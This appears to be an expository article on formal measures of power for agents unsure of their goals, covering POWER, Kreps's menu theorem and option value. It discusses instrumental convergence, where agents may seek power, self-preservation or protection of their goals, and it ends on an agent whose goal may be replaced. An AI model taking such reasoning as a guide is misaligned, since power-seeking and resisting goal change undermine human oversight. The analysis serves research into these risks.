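# Formal definitions of power for agents that are uncertain about their own goals

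## What does power mean when the goal is unknown?

In decision theory and AI research, a formal definition of power describes how much an agent could bring about from a given position, without first specifying what the agent wants. Economists came to the subject by studying people who keep their options open because they do not yet know their own tastes. Philosophers and computer scientists came to it by asking whether artificial agents with very different goals would still behave alike, and whether most of them would try to gain control over their surroundings.

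A definition of power should agree with some ordinary judgements. Money helps with most aims, so a rich person has more power than a poor one, other things equal, even if we know nothing about their plans. A prisoner can do little, and a dead agent can do nothing. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) start from the judgements about wealth and imprisonment in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Tarsney (2025) makes the judgement about death precise in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*: only one course of events remains open to an agent once it is dead, and, with a little idealisation, the agent could have produced the same course of events while alive by doing nothing.

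Money and freedom are not useful for every goal. Money does not help someone whose only aim is to own nothing. A man who wants above all to be in prison has what he wants once he is there, but nobody would call him powerful.

### Ability and success

"Power" can mean the ability to get what one wants, which the contented prisoner has, or the ability to bring about many different outcomes, which he lacks. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow explains why the first sense is of no use to an observer who doesn't know the agent's ends. Which abilities help an agent, and what it minds giving up, depend on its ends, so the observer can't tell what would give it power. The first sense also makes it trivial that power is useful. Gallow points out that free birthday candles are useful in the same sense. But an observer can often work out the range of outcomes an agent could bring about from facts about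 its situation, such as which doors open, how much money there is, and what happens when someone pulls the lever.

Political theorists drew a similar line between power and luck. In Brian Barry's version, which Lukes and Haglund discuss in *Power and Luck* (2005), luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but no more powerful. Keith Dowding used this distinction to call the owners of capital "systematically lucky" because governments so regularly serve their interests. Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists constrain politicians simply by going about their business, which is a form of power even if nobody is trying to exert it. Their objection seems fair, but it concerns why outcomes fit the owners' interests and gives no reason to measure power by the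 fit itself. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) defends the thesis that some agents have structural power. He grants that it clashes with the strong intuitions that agents' power works only through their intentional actions and that it consists in a capacity to help cause outcomes. To anyone who shares those intuitions, talk of passive or non-causal power seems to confuse power with prospects for success.

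Barry and Dowding hold an agent's wants fixed and ask how much opposition from other people it could overcome. The formal definitions mostly hold the surroundings fixed, including other people, and vary the agent's goal instead. In an example of Tarsney's, some friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so meek that he would go along with any topping another suggested. Each then has absolute power over the pizza, since he could bring about any result. On Barry's approach, one would also ask what happens when the friends are stubborn. In the formal sense, then, one agent can gain power without another losing it. Such power is "power to" and need not be "power over", a distinction that Abizadeh (2021), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, also defends for social power.

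Turner and colleagues place their definition within the dispositional view of power, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent can have such an ability without using it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Power and Technology* illustrates this with an example from Faridun Sattarov's book on the subject, in which a literate person has the ability to read even while asleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet has the general ability to serve, while an equally trained player on the service line also has the specific ability. Formal definitions deal in something close to specific ability, because they assess an agent in its circumstances, but they also count whatever it could get to later. If the player without a racquet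 can fetch one and walk to a court, a serve is among the things she can bring about.

### A journey in two formalisms

Suppose a traveller's day has three possible outcomes: she ends it at the coast, in the mountains or back home. She can buy a fixed ticket, good only for the coast, or an open ticket at the same price, good for the coast or the mountains. The coast train always runs. The mountain train runs with probability 0.8, and if it doesn't run, she goes home. Choosing the mountains gives her a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes, with probability 0.8 on the mountains and 0.2 on home. Choosing the coast also gives her a lottery, with probability 1 on the coast. Each ticket leaves her with an option set, or menu, which is the set of lotteries she can still choose from after buying it. The menu contains one lottery if she buys the fixed ticket and two if she buys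 the open ticket.

A utility function represents her goal by giving each outcome a number for how much she wants it. Suppose she gives the mountains 1, the coast 0.5 and home 0. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its probability. The mountain train has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and the coast has 0.5. If she maximises expected utility, the open ticket is worth 0.8 to her and the fixed ticket 0.5. If the numbers for the coast and the mountains were swapped, both tickets would be worth 1. No utility function makes the fixed ticket better, since the open ticket allows every choice the fixed one does. The scale of the numbers is arbitrary, since doubling them all or adding the same amount to each leaves every choice unchanged.

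The journey can be drawn as a decision tree. It branches at choice nodes, where the traveller picks, and at chance nodes, where each branch has a probability. Every path ends in an outcome. Tarsney defines power for finite trees like this one. A strategy specifies what to do at each choice node and produces one lottery over final outcomes, so each position in the tree has a set of available lotteries.

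Turner and colleagues instead use the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards. It has states (the three places), actions (boarding a train, staying put), transitions, which give the probability of each next state after each action, and rewards. Here each state has a single number as its reward, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. The process need not end. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward *r* that arrives *t* steps from now contributes γᵗ*r*.

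Suppose the traveller stays for good wherever she arrives, and tries the mountain train again the next day if it fails to run. A day in the mountains now brings reward 1, a day at the coast 0.9 and a day at home 0. With γ = 0.9, heading for the mountains from home is worth about 8.8 and heading for the coast 8.1. With γ = 0.3, which makes her less patient, the coast is slightly better, at 0.39 against 0.36. A state's optimal value is the highest expected discounted total reward she can get from it. Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, is a normalised average of a state's optimal values over many reward functions.

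### Whose ignorance?

An agent may not know its own goal. People often don't know theirs, and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) suggests that humans may let their values drift partly because they do not know precisely what those values are. Someone unsure whether she will want the coast or the mountains tomorrow has her own reason to buy a ticket that lets her decide later. The economist David Kreps's theorem about choices between menus concerns people like her.

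Alternatively, the agent may know exactly what it wants while an observer does not. In Tarsney's model, agents are certain of their utilities and certain that these will not change, and the probabilities over goals represent the uncertainty of someone trying to predict the agents. Turner and colleagues likewise use a distribution over reward functions to represent "our prior beliefs" about an agent, for example when engineers expect to deploy a system but don't know the exact reward it will pursue.

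In both cases one can write down the same formula: for each possible goal, take the best expected utility the position allows, then average over the goals by their probability. What follows from the result is not the same. Suppose the fixed ticket now comes with a free lunch, and that there are two possible goals, with these values for the best use of each ticket:

| Possible goal | Probability | Fixed ticket with lunch | Open ticket |
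|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the coast | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Prefers the mountains | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average | | 0.92 | 0.935 |

A traveller who is unsure which of these goals is hers, but will find out before she boards, should buy the open ticket, because it has the higher average value across the goals and that average is her expected utility. If she will not find out in time, the calculation changes, because she can no longer choose her train to fit her goal. If she knows her goal and only the ticket clerk does not, the clerk should predict with 90 per cent confidence that she will buy the fixed ticket. The open ticket's average is higher only because the few travellers who want it gain a great deal from it, and no traveller who knows her goal is maximising that average.

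To average utilities across different goals, the observer also needs a common scale. The scale of each utility function is arbitrary, so the travellers' choices can't provide one. A high average may therefore justify a person in keeping her own options open but still be poor evidence about what a stranger will do.

### How power entered the argument

The observer's problem is the one that matters for Bostrom's claim about instrumental convergence. An agent pursues an instrumental goal for the sake of something else and a final goal for its own sake. Bostrom claims that attaining any of several instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The claim offers a way to predict an artificial agent's behaviour when its designers' intentions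 are no guide and it has inherited no human motives.

Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources, but not power itself. As Tarsney observes, the concept plays little explicit part in Bostrom's paper or in Stephen Omohundro's earlier work on the same theme, and later writers, including Joseph Carlsmith, made it central. The concept is attractive partly because it could cover most of the list. An agent must survive to have any power to pursue its goals, and information, intelligence and resources all seem to add to that power. Whether resources belong under the concept, though, depends on whether they widen an agent's options in general or only help with some goals. The concept also connects the list to the fear behind it, that a very capable agent might gain power at humanity's expense.

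Gallow distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's formulation, that something is valuable to have and that it is rational to pursue. The first can be true without the second. Gallow says a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. A definition of power bears most directly on what is valuable to have. Predicting what an agent will pursue requires further premises about the time and resources required, the risks and the alternatives.

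### Five tests for a definition

The examples so far suggest five conditions that a definition of power should meet when the goal is unknown.

*Adding options never reduces power.* The open ticket should never count as less powerful than the fixed one. This condition holds when outcomes are described in enough detail to include any harm that comes from having more options. Gallow objects that larger menus can do harm, because they take longer to think through and may provoke resentment in people with smaller ones. This is true of menus in ordinary life, but if deliberating makes the traveller an hour late, the larger menu contains "the coast, an hour late" instead of "the coast", so it doesn't just add an option to the old menu.

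*An option adds no power if no goal makes it strictly better than the alternatives.* Suppose the traveller may also toss a coin to decide between the two trains. The expected utility of tossing is halfway between those of the trains, so whatever her goal, one of the trains is at least as good. Turner and colleagues exclude such options from their comparisons, giving the example of an agent that moves back and forth forever between two states when it could stay in either. An option that merely seems perverse, such as going straight home, still counts because some utility function ranks it highest.

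Duplicate options should not count towards power either. If a second train to the coast leaves at the same time from the next platform, the traveller has another action available but can't bring about any new outcome. This test can be hard to apply, because someone might care about the platform, in which case the trains are not duplicates. Every definition therefore depends on first deciding which outcomes are distinct.

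An agent's power depends on how reliably it can reach outcomes, as well as on which outcomes it can reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the sense in which anyone can roll a six with a fair die from the ability of someone who controls the result. A thief guessing a safe's four-digit code has a one in ten thousand chance of opening it. If we only list the outcomes an agent might reach, we would count the thief and the owner as equally powerful. A mountain train that runs 99 days in 100 should give the traveller more power than one that runs 80 days in 100.

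An agent's power should not depend on which goal it holds. Tarsney makes this precise by treating two positions as equally powerful if consistently swapping the names of outcomes turns one position's set of lotteries into the other's. For example, a ticket that lets a traveller choose between the coast and home confers as much power as an equally reliable ticket for the mountains or home, whatever the traveller prefers. Averaging over goals does not by itself guarantee this. Turner and colleagues point out that if all the probability falls on the single goal of being in an inescapable state, that state receives the highest POWER.

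A definition could meet all five conditions and still leave many positions hard to compare. For example, one ticket might reach either of two towns for certain, while another reaches any one of ten other towns, but by trains that run only half the time. A traveller who would be happy in any of the twelve towns and only wants to avoid being stuck at home does better with the first ticket. If she wants to reach just one of the twelve, and we have no idea which, she does better with the second, which gives her a five in twelve chance of getting there, compared with two in twelve for the first.

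## What do choices between sets of options reveal about uncertain goals?

A traveller may have to choose between a ticket that is sure to get her to either of two towns and one that might get her to any of ten. The better choice depends on where she may later want to go, so we can learn something about what she expects to want by seeing which ticket she buys. The economist David Kreps worked out how much we could learn about an agent's possible later goals if we knew how the agent ranked every set of options.

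The idea is older than his theorem. In *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962), Tjalling Koopmans tried to formalise what he later called, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, "a present preference for flexibility in future preferences". He had in mind a planner who builds equipment that can make many kinds of goods, although more specialised equipment would be cheaper if the planner already knew what to produce. Such a planner gives up some satisfaction now "to leave open more doors in the future". Koopmans thought the idea had practical importance, but he admitted that it was hard to formalise and that his own attempt had not got very far.

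### Steak, chicken or both

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) looked only at how someone ranks sets of options from which she will later choose one option. Suppose a diner must book a restaurant now for a dinner some months away. The restaurants differ only in their menus, and she will order one dish.

If a diner already knows what she will want, she values a menu exactly as much as the best dish on it. So if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she is indifferent between A and A ∪ B, the menu that contains every dish from both.

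Now suppose she will want steak with probability 0.9 and chicken with probability 0.1. She gets utility 1 from the dish she turns out to want and 0 from the other. A restaurant that serves only steak is worth 0.9 to her, and one that serves only chicken is worth 0.1. A restaurant that serves both is worth 1, because she will know what she wants by the time she orders. No fixed ranking of the two dishes could explain this, because the combined menu is worth more than either dish alone only if each dish is sometimes better than the other.

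Kreps's theorem applies to any complete and transitive ranking of the menus that one can make from a finite list of items. It has two axioms:

1. If A contains everything in B, then A is at least as good as B.
2. If adding B to A makes no difference, then adding B to any larger menu A ∪ C makes no difference either.

The first axiom is preference for flexibility. The second is that if adding an option to a menu makes no difference, it still makes no difference after the menu is enlarged. Suppose that adding tofu to a menu of steak and chicken makes no difference to a diner. If she judges menus by what she will order from them, then whatever her mood on the night, either the steak or the chicken will suit her at least as well as the tofu. That will still be true if the restaurant adds fish, so the tofu will still make no difference to her.

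The axiom would be unsuitable for things that people use together. A left glove adds nothing to a shop that sells only umbrellas, but it may add a lot to one that also sells right gloves. The diner will take only one item from the menu, so she cannot use items together. The axiom does allow an item to improve a small menu and add nothing to a larger one. For example, chicken may improve a menu of steak but add nothing to a menu of steak and duck, if she prefers duck to chicken in every mood.

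Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies both axioms exactly when we can find a finite set of taste states *s*, and a number U(*b*, *s*) for each item *b* in each state, such that the ranking orders menus by

V(A) = Σₛ max U(*b*, *s*), where the maximum is over the items *b* in A.

A taste state is one possible later preference, which we called a possible goal when discussing the traveller. To value a menu, we find its best item in each taste state and add up the utilities of those items. The restaurant example has two states. Steak has a utility of 0.9 in one and chicken has a utility of 0.1 in the other, and these utilities already include the probabilities of the states. The formula has the same form as Turner and colleagues' POWER.

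Any ranking of this form satisfies both axioms. Adding items to a menu can't make its best item worse. If adding B to A doesn't raise the sum, then B contains nothing better than the best of A in any state, so adding B can't improve a menu that already includes A. The converse is more surprising because it starts with only a ranking of menus. If that ranking satisfies the two axioms, there must be a list of possible tastes that produces it.

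### How the proof builds the taste states

Menu A *dominates* menu B if the agent is indifferent between A and A ∪ B. This relation depends only on how she ranks menus, so we can work it out without knowing her tastes.

If A dominates both B and C, it also dominates B ∪ C. Adding B to A makes no difference to the agent, so by the second axiom, adding B to A ∪ C makes no difference either. Adding C to A also makes no difference, so the agent is indifferent between A, A ∪ C and A ∪ B ∪ C. Because the list of items is finite, we can keep combining dominated sets until we reach the largest set that A dominates, which we call f(A).

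*A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications* (Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique, 2022) illustrates this map with two people, Alice and Bob, and three items, which we can take to be steak, chicken and soup. Alice knows that she prefers steak to chicken and chicken to soup. Bob may have the same preferences, or he may prefer chicken to steak and steak to soup. For Alice, a menu with only steak on it dominates all three items, so f({steak}) contains all of them. For Bob, f({steak}) contains steak and soup but not chicken.

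The axioms imply that A and f(A) are equally good, that adding items to A never removes anything from f(A), and that applying f a second time changes nothing. Since f also never drops an item from A, the last two properties make it a closure operator. A menu is *full* if it contains everything it dominates. Bob's full menus are soup alone, steak with soup, chicken with soup, and the whole list.

For every full menu except the whole list, we introduce a taste state in which each item on that menu is worth 0 and every other item is worth 1. Bob's menu of steak and soup gives a state in which only chicken is worth 1. His menu of chicken and soup gives a state in which only steak is worth 1, and soup alone gives a state in which steak and chicken are each worth 1. In each state, a menu A scores 0 if the full menu contains all of A, and 1 otherwise. A full menu contains A exactly when it contains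 f(A), so A's scores across all the states determine f(A), and hence how good A is. If A scores at least as high as B in every state and higher in some state, then f(A) contains all of f(B) and at least one other item, and the axioms imply that the agent strictly prefers A.

We still have to weight the states so that the weighted scores add up to the right ranking. Suppose Bob prefers the steak-only menu to the chicken-only menu. We can give weight 2 to the state in which he values only steak, weight 1 to the state in which he values only chicken, and weight 1 to the state in which he would be happy with either. A menu with both steak and chicken then gets 4, steak alone gets 3, chicken alone gets 2 and soup alone gets 0, as required. Weights like these always exist. Only the order of the menus matters, so we can make the gaps between the scores of bad menus much larger than the gaps between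 those of good ones, and if we make them large enough, every weight is positive.

This construction gave Bob three taste states, although we began by supposing that he had two possible tastes. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique calculate the smallest number of states needed when they can be combined in any increasing way, not only by a sum. They discard every full menu that is the overlap of other full menus, then find the size of the largest group of remaining menus in which no menu contains another. This number is two for Bob and one for Alice.

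### Different tastes, the same choices

Kreps's theorem is an "as if" result. It shows that the agent ranks menus as someone uncertain about her later tastes would, but she might have another reason for ranking them that way. For example, a diner who always prefers the menu with more dishes may never have thought about what she will want to eat. Her ranking still satisfies both axioms, so it has a representation with taste states.

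It has more than one, in fact. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, use this ranking to show how little it settles about the states. With three dishes, either of the following lists of tastes would produce it:

| | Steak | Chicken | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list, taste 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First list, taste 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First list, taste 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
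| Second list, taste 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second list, taste 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second list, taste 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

On the first list, any menu of one dish is worth 4, any menu of two is worth 5 and the full menu is worth 6. On the second, the values are 3, 5 and 6. The lists have no taste in common, since every taste on the first involves a tie and no taste on the second does. Neither list is longer than necessary, because Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique calculate that this ranking needs at least three tastes. Combining the two lists gives a third representation with six tastes. So we can't measure how uncertain the diner is by counting the tastes in a representation of her choices.

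We also can't tell whether she adds up her utilities across the taste states or combines them in some other way. Suppose she has the utilities on the first list, but multiplies a menu's best utilities for tastes 1 and 2 and then adds its best utility for taste 3. Any single dish is now worth 3, fish with either other dish is worth 4, steak with chicken is worth 5 and the full menu is worth 6. Addition gives the same order if we change the utilities in the three states to 3, 0 and 4 for steak, 0, 3 and 4 for chicken, and 1, 1 and 5 for fish. The totals are then 7, 9, 10 and 11. Kreps showed that every ranking with a representation that increases in each state's best utility also has one that is a sum.

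Kreps infers an agent's possible tastes from her preferences between menus, but many sets of tastes fit the same preferences. This makes his theorem weaker than it may look beside its nearest relative, Leonard Savage's theory of subjective probability, in which only one set of probabilities fits a person's preferences between bets. The agent may also be unable to list her possible tastes herself. Kreps later reinterpreted his result as a model of someone who knows she has failed to foresee some of what might happen. Dekel and colleagues deliberately leave open whether such a person has the possible tastes in mind or only acts as though she did.

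### Putting lotteries on the menu

Dekel and colleagues reach much stronger conclusions by letting menus contain lotteries and assuming that the agent will maximise expected utility, whatever she turns out to want.

Suppose the diner who counts dishes has a menu with two items, steak and a coin toss that gets her chicken or fish. With the first list of tastes, she gains nothing from a third item, a coin toss between steak and chicken. Her best expected utilities from the original menu are 2, 1.5 and 1.5, and the new coin toss doesn't improve any of them, so the menu is worth 5 with or without it. With the second list, the original menu gives her 2, 1 and 1.5, a total of 4.5. The new coin toss raises the expected utility for taste 2 from 1 to 1.5, which brings the total to 5. A diner with the second list would therefore want the extra item and a diner with the first would not care, although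 they agree about every menu of definite dishes.

The general argument is geometric. Every lottery over three dishes can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the indifference curves of someone who maximises expected utility are parallel straight lines across it. Suppose two finite lists of tastes represent the same ranking of menus, but one taste, say a taste for fish, is only on the second list. For each taste on either list, we draw one indifference line and remove the lotteries that the taste ranks above it. We can always choose the lines so that each forms part of the edge of the remaining region, which we then treat as a menu.

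Now rub out the line for the fish taste, so that the menu expands on that side. The other tastes gain nothing, because their own lines still limit what they can get. According to the first list, then, the agent must be indifferent to the expansion. According to the second she gains from it if the fish taste is the one she ends up with. Since both lists represent the same ranking, the second can be right only if that gain doesn't count. Dekel and colleagues show that essentially every comparison in which only the fish taste matters comes down to one like this. The fish taste therefore makes no difference to how she ranks menus, and we can cross it off. Once we have crossed off every idle taste, the two lists are the same. (If a list is infinite, there is some remaining freedom about tastes that are limits of others on the list.)

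A list of this kind exists under quite weak conditions. The agent's ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, she must not be indifferent between all menus, and she must not care whether she may also randomise between the items on a menu. To get a weighted sum over tastes, Dekel and colleagues add a version of the independence axiom. If the agent prefers menu A to menu B, she must also prefer a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C, where mixing two menus means mixing each lottery in one with each lottery in the other in fixed proportions. They argue that an agent who is sure she will maximise expected utility later has no reason to distinguish between a mixed menu and a gamble on which menu she will get. Some rankings cannot be represented as a weighted sum over tastes, and any ranking that can has essentially only one such representation.

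The corrigendum to *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and colleagues, 2007) shows that the original axioms were slightly too weak. It gives a counterexample from Jacob Sagi, in which an agent with two possible tastes values a menu by multiplying the utilities of each taste's best option instead of adding them. Prize *a* is worth 0 to both tastes, *b* is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second, and *c* is worth 2 to both. Adding *b* to a menu of *a* alone leaves the product at 0. But if the menu also has a lottery that gives a one in four chance of *c* and otherwise *a*, which is worth 0.5 to both tastes, adding *b* raises the product from 0.25 to 0.5. This violates Kreps's second axiom, because *b* adds value only when the lottery is also available. The corrigendum excludes such cases by requiring indifference, as well as strict preference, to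 survive mixing when one menu contains the other. The weighted sum had a different gap, which a stronger continuity axiom fills. Agents with a preference for flexibility, who never mind having a larger menu, don't need that extra axiom, so the original conditions are enough to give them a weighted sum with positive weights.

We can compare agents when each has a unique list of tastes. If every addition to a menu that benefits Alice also benefits Bob, then every taste that gives Alice a reason to want flexibility must be on Bob's list too. This comparison was impossible when the same choices fitted both three tastes and six. Dekel and colleagues also allow for tastes that give an agent a reason to want a smaller menu, and can identify them.

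Inferring uncertain goals from choices between menus depends on the assumption that each possible later taste satisfies expected utility. Dekel and colleagues point out that someone who knows her later taste, but whose taste violates expected utility, may rank menus just like someone with several possible tastes that satisfy it. What looks like uncertainty may therefore be a single unusual taste. This matters less in the debate about artificial agents than it might elsewhere, because models such as Tarsney's already assume that agents maximise expected utility, but a real system might not.

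### Probability or importance?

Even when we know which tastes are possible, we may not be able to infer from an agent's choices between menus how likely she thinks each taste is. The first diner thought she would want steak with probability 0.9, and each dish was worth 1 to her if she wanted it. Suppose a second diner thinks she is equally likely to want steak or chicken, but steak is worth 1.8 to her if she wants it and chicken only 0.2. Her steak-only menu is worth 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, her chicken-only menu is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the combined menu is worth 1. The two diners therefore assign the same value to every menu, including every menu of lotteries. We can infer only the product of a taste's probability and the scale of its utilities from their choices, and we can divide that product between the two factors however we like. So even if we knew an agent's full ranking of menus, we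 would still lack the common scale needed to average over her possible goals.

Dekel and colleagues suggest a solution that requires something whose value doesn't vary with the agent's tastes. Suppose a dollar is worth 0.1 to each diner whatever she feels like eating. We ask both diners whether a restaurant that serves free chicken would be better if it also served steak for 12 dollars. The first diner would never pay that much, because steak is worth at most 1 to her and 12 dollars is worth 1.2. The second would pay it whenever she wanted steak, and would come out 0.6 ahead. So the second diner prefers the restaurant that also serves steak, and the first is indifferent. If money has the same value in every taste state, choices like this identify the probabilities. Dekel and colleagues did not work out which axioms would guarantee a representation in which money has this property.

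That solution works for dinner because the diner's mood doesn't affect what she will do with the rest of her money. It is much less clear that it would work for an agent who is uncertain about her final goals, since money can't serve as the common unit if it helps with some goals but not others.

We could also watch what the agent chooses from a menu once she has it. If both diners often eat at restaurants that serve steak and chicken, and their expectations about their own tastes are accurate, the first should order steak about nine times in ten and the second about half the time. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, credit David Ahn and Todd Sarver with combining the two kinds of evidence for agents who are uncertain about their tastes. They apply the method to an agent who is instead uncertain about the world, receives some private information before she chooses, and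 expects other people to judge her choice with hindsight. A doctor, for example, might exclude an experimental treatment from the options she will consider, even though it would sometimes be the best choice, because patients who would have done better on it could later ask why she hadn't used it.

In Cheung and Wang's numerical case, including the experimental treatment raises the expected medical benefit from 6 to 6.5, but also raises the expected gap between what the doctor achieves and what she could have achieved with hindsight from 2 to 3.5. She excludes the treatment if she gives each unit of that gap a weight of more than a third. An observer who knows only how she ranks menus can't work out both this weight and how good her private information is, because a doctor with better information and a larger weight may rank the menus in the same way. The ranking only sets a lower limit for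 the two together. The weight affects which options she wants to have but not which of them she picks, so the observer can learn how good her information is from the treatments she later chooses, and then calculate the weight.

This method needs many choices by the same agent, or by agents we have reason to think are alike. For example, a diner's mood varies from evening to evening, and we can count how often she orders steak. But if an agent discovers its final goal only once, we see one outcome, and we can't tell from it whether the agent had thought that goal nearly certain or no more likely than several others.

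## When does an agent unsure of its own goal gain by keeping options open?

Uncertainty about her tastes gives a diner a reason to want a choice of dishes only if she expects to learn more before she has to choose. Suppose she will want steak with probability 0.9 and chicken otherwise. If she orders at the table, she will know by then what she wants, so she prefers a menu with both dishes to a steak-only menu. If the restaurant instead takes her order when she books, she will order steak from either menu, and each gives her a 0.9 chance of getting the dish she wants.

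In a simple example, an agent has goal A with probability 0.6 and goal B with probability 0.4. It must eventually commit to one of them, and it gets a reward of 1 if it picks its actual goal and 0 otherwise. It can commit now or wait, but waiting reduces its reward by *c*. If it commits now, it should choose A, for an expected reward of 0.6. If it will learn its goal while it waits, it will choose correctly and get 1 − *c*, so it should wait if *c* is below 0.4. If it will learn nothing, it will still choose A and expect only 0.6 − *c*, so it should commit now, however unsure it is.

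Between these extremes, the agent might get a signal that points to its actual goal with probability *q*. If *q* is above 0.6, the agent should follow the signal, and waiting for it is better than choosing immediately if *c* is below *q* − 0.6. A signal with an accuracy of 0.8 is worth waiting for if *c* is below 0.2. A signal with an accuracy of 0.55 carries some information but is worth nothing, because the agent would still think A slightly more likely after a signal for B, so it would choose A either way.

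For an agent that will learn its goal completely, the value of flexibility is

E[max U(*x*, *g*)] − max E[U(*x*, *g*)],

where *x* is an option, *g* is a possible goal, each maximum is over the options and E is the average over the goals, weighted by their probabilities. The first term is the same kind of average as POWER. To get the second, we average each option's value over the goals before we look for the best option. The difference in the example is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. It can't be negative, because the best option for each goal is at least as good for that goal as any single option the agent might pick for all of them. It is zero if one option is best for every goal the agent might have.

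An agent that can't learn about its reward function behaves exactly as if its goal were to maximise the average of all the possible reward functions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a well-known fact about Markov decision processes.

### The compromise that adds no power

The averaged goal may favour an option that none of the possible goals would. Suppose the agent can also choose a compromise that is worth 0.7 whether its goal is A or B. If it will never learn which goal it has, it should take the compromise, since committing to A is worth only 0.6. If it will learn its goal before choosing, it should commit to that goal, which is worth 1. With a signal of accuracy 0.75, it should commit to A after a signal for A but take the compromise after a signal for B, because it would then be only two-thirds sure of B.

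POWER and the sum in Kreps's theorem are both computed from the best option for each possible goal, so adding the compromise raises neither. They measure what a position is worth to an agent that will know its goal when it acts, and they omit the compromise's value to an agent that must act without knowing its goal. It is therefore reasonable to say that an option adds power only if it is strictly best for some goal, but this test is a poor guide to what an agent that stays uncertain should want.

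*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), an anonymous entry to a research contest, illustrates the case for waiting with a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get them stuck. Each box has to reach a target of its own colour, but in half of the games a box's colour stays hidden for the first two steps. In the entry's demonstration, a small agent trained by reinforcement learning stops in front of that box and pushes it only after the colour appears.

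### Free information

Learning one's goal is much like learning any other fact that bears on a decision. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under standard assumptions, free information can't lower the expected utility of someone who has yet to choose. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof. Suppose an agent will see one of several possible results *e*, each with probability P(*e*). We can write the value of choosing after seeing the result, and the value of choosing now, as

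Σₑ P(*e*) max E[U | *e*] and max Σₑ P(*e*) E[U | *e*],

where each maximum is over the agent's acts. The two expressions differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. An agent that can choose a different act for each result does at least as well as one that must choose a single act for all of them. It does strictly better if no single act is best after every result it might see. Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

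Getting the information must not use up anything the agent values or change what it can do afterwards. Skyrms gives the example of a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it, which uses up the match. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. A prisoner who expects his captor to insert a "mindworm" that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows has good reason to avoid the experiment.

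Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts that artificial agents will meet these conditions. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that gives any positive probability to updating wrongly should refuse free information in some situations. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may also refuse it, because evidence is sometimes misleading. These agents might still welcome information nearly all the time, but Good's theorem no longer guarantees that they will.

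### Choices that cannot be undone

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry (1974) introduced the same idea into environmental economics. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version. Planners can develop a piece of land now or wait to decide until a second period, when they will know what development is worth. They can't restore the land once they develop it.

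Suppose that from the second period onwards a dam in a wild valley will be worth either 6 or −4, with equal probability, compared with leaving the valley alone. If the planners build now, they can expect 1 from the later period. If they wait, they will learn which value is correct and build only if it is 6, so they can expect 3. Planners who forget that they will learn this value waiting at only 1, because they assume they would build anyway. They will build now for any gain in the first period, however small. Planners who remember will build now only if that gain is more than 2.

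The difference of 2 is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher concedes that "generations of benefit/cost analysts", himself included, had replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages. He also shows that quasi-option value is the same quantity as the value, in investment theory, of a firm's option to postpone building a factory. The firm benefits from this option only if it can postpone building and also learns something in the meantime. The OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis therefore lists the opportunity to learn, along with uncertainty and irreversibility, as a condition for this kind of value.

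The information may be worth less than 2 to the planners overall. If building early would gain them 1, planners who expected to learn nothing would build at once and could expect 2 in total. Planners who expect to learn can get 3 by waiting, which is only 1 more. For this reason, Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes option value from the value of information in the whole decision. He also finds that some of the results change when development is a matter of degree.

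Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher also assume that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. If the planners could find out what the dam was worth only by building it, waiting would teach them nothing. Keeping options open also fails to resolve some uncertainty about goals. A student who wonders whether she wants to be a surgeon, for example, may have to give up several other careers to find out.

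### Learning a goal or having it changed

In all these examples the agent has a fixed goal but is unsure what that goal is. Now suppose the agent knows its goal is A, but also knows that someone will replace A with B with probability 0.4 before it acts. An observer would still see the agent commit to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4, but committing to B is a failure by the agent's present goal.

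| The agent's situation | Commit to A now | Keep both options at no cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of its goal, and will learn it | 0.6 | 1 |
| Unsure of its goal, and will not learn it | 0.6 | 0.6 |
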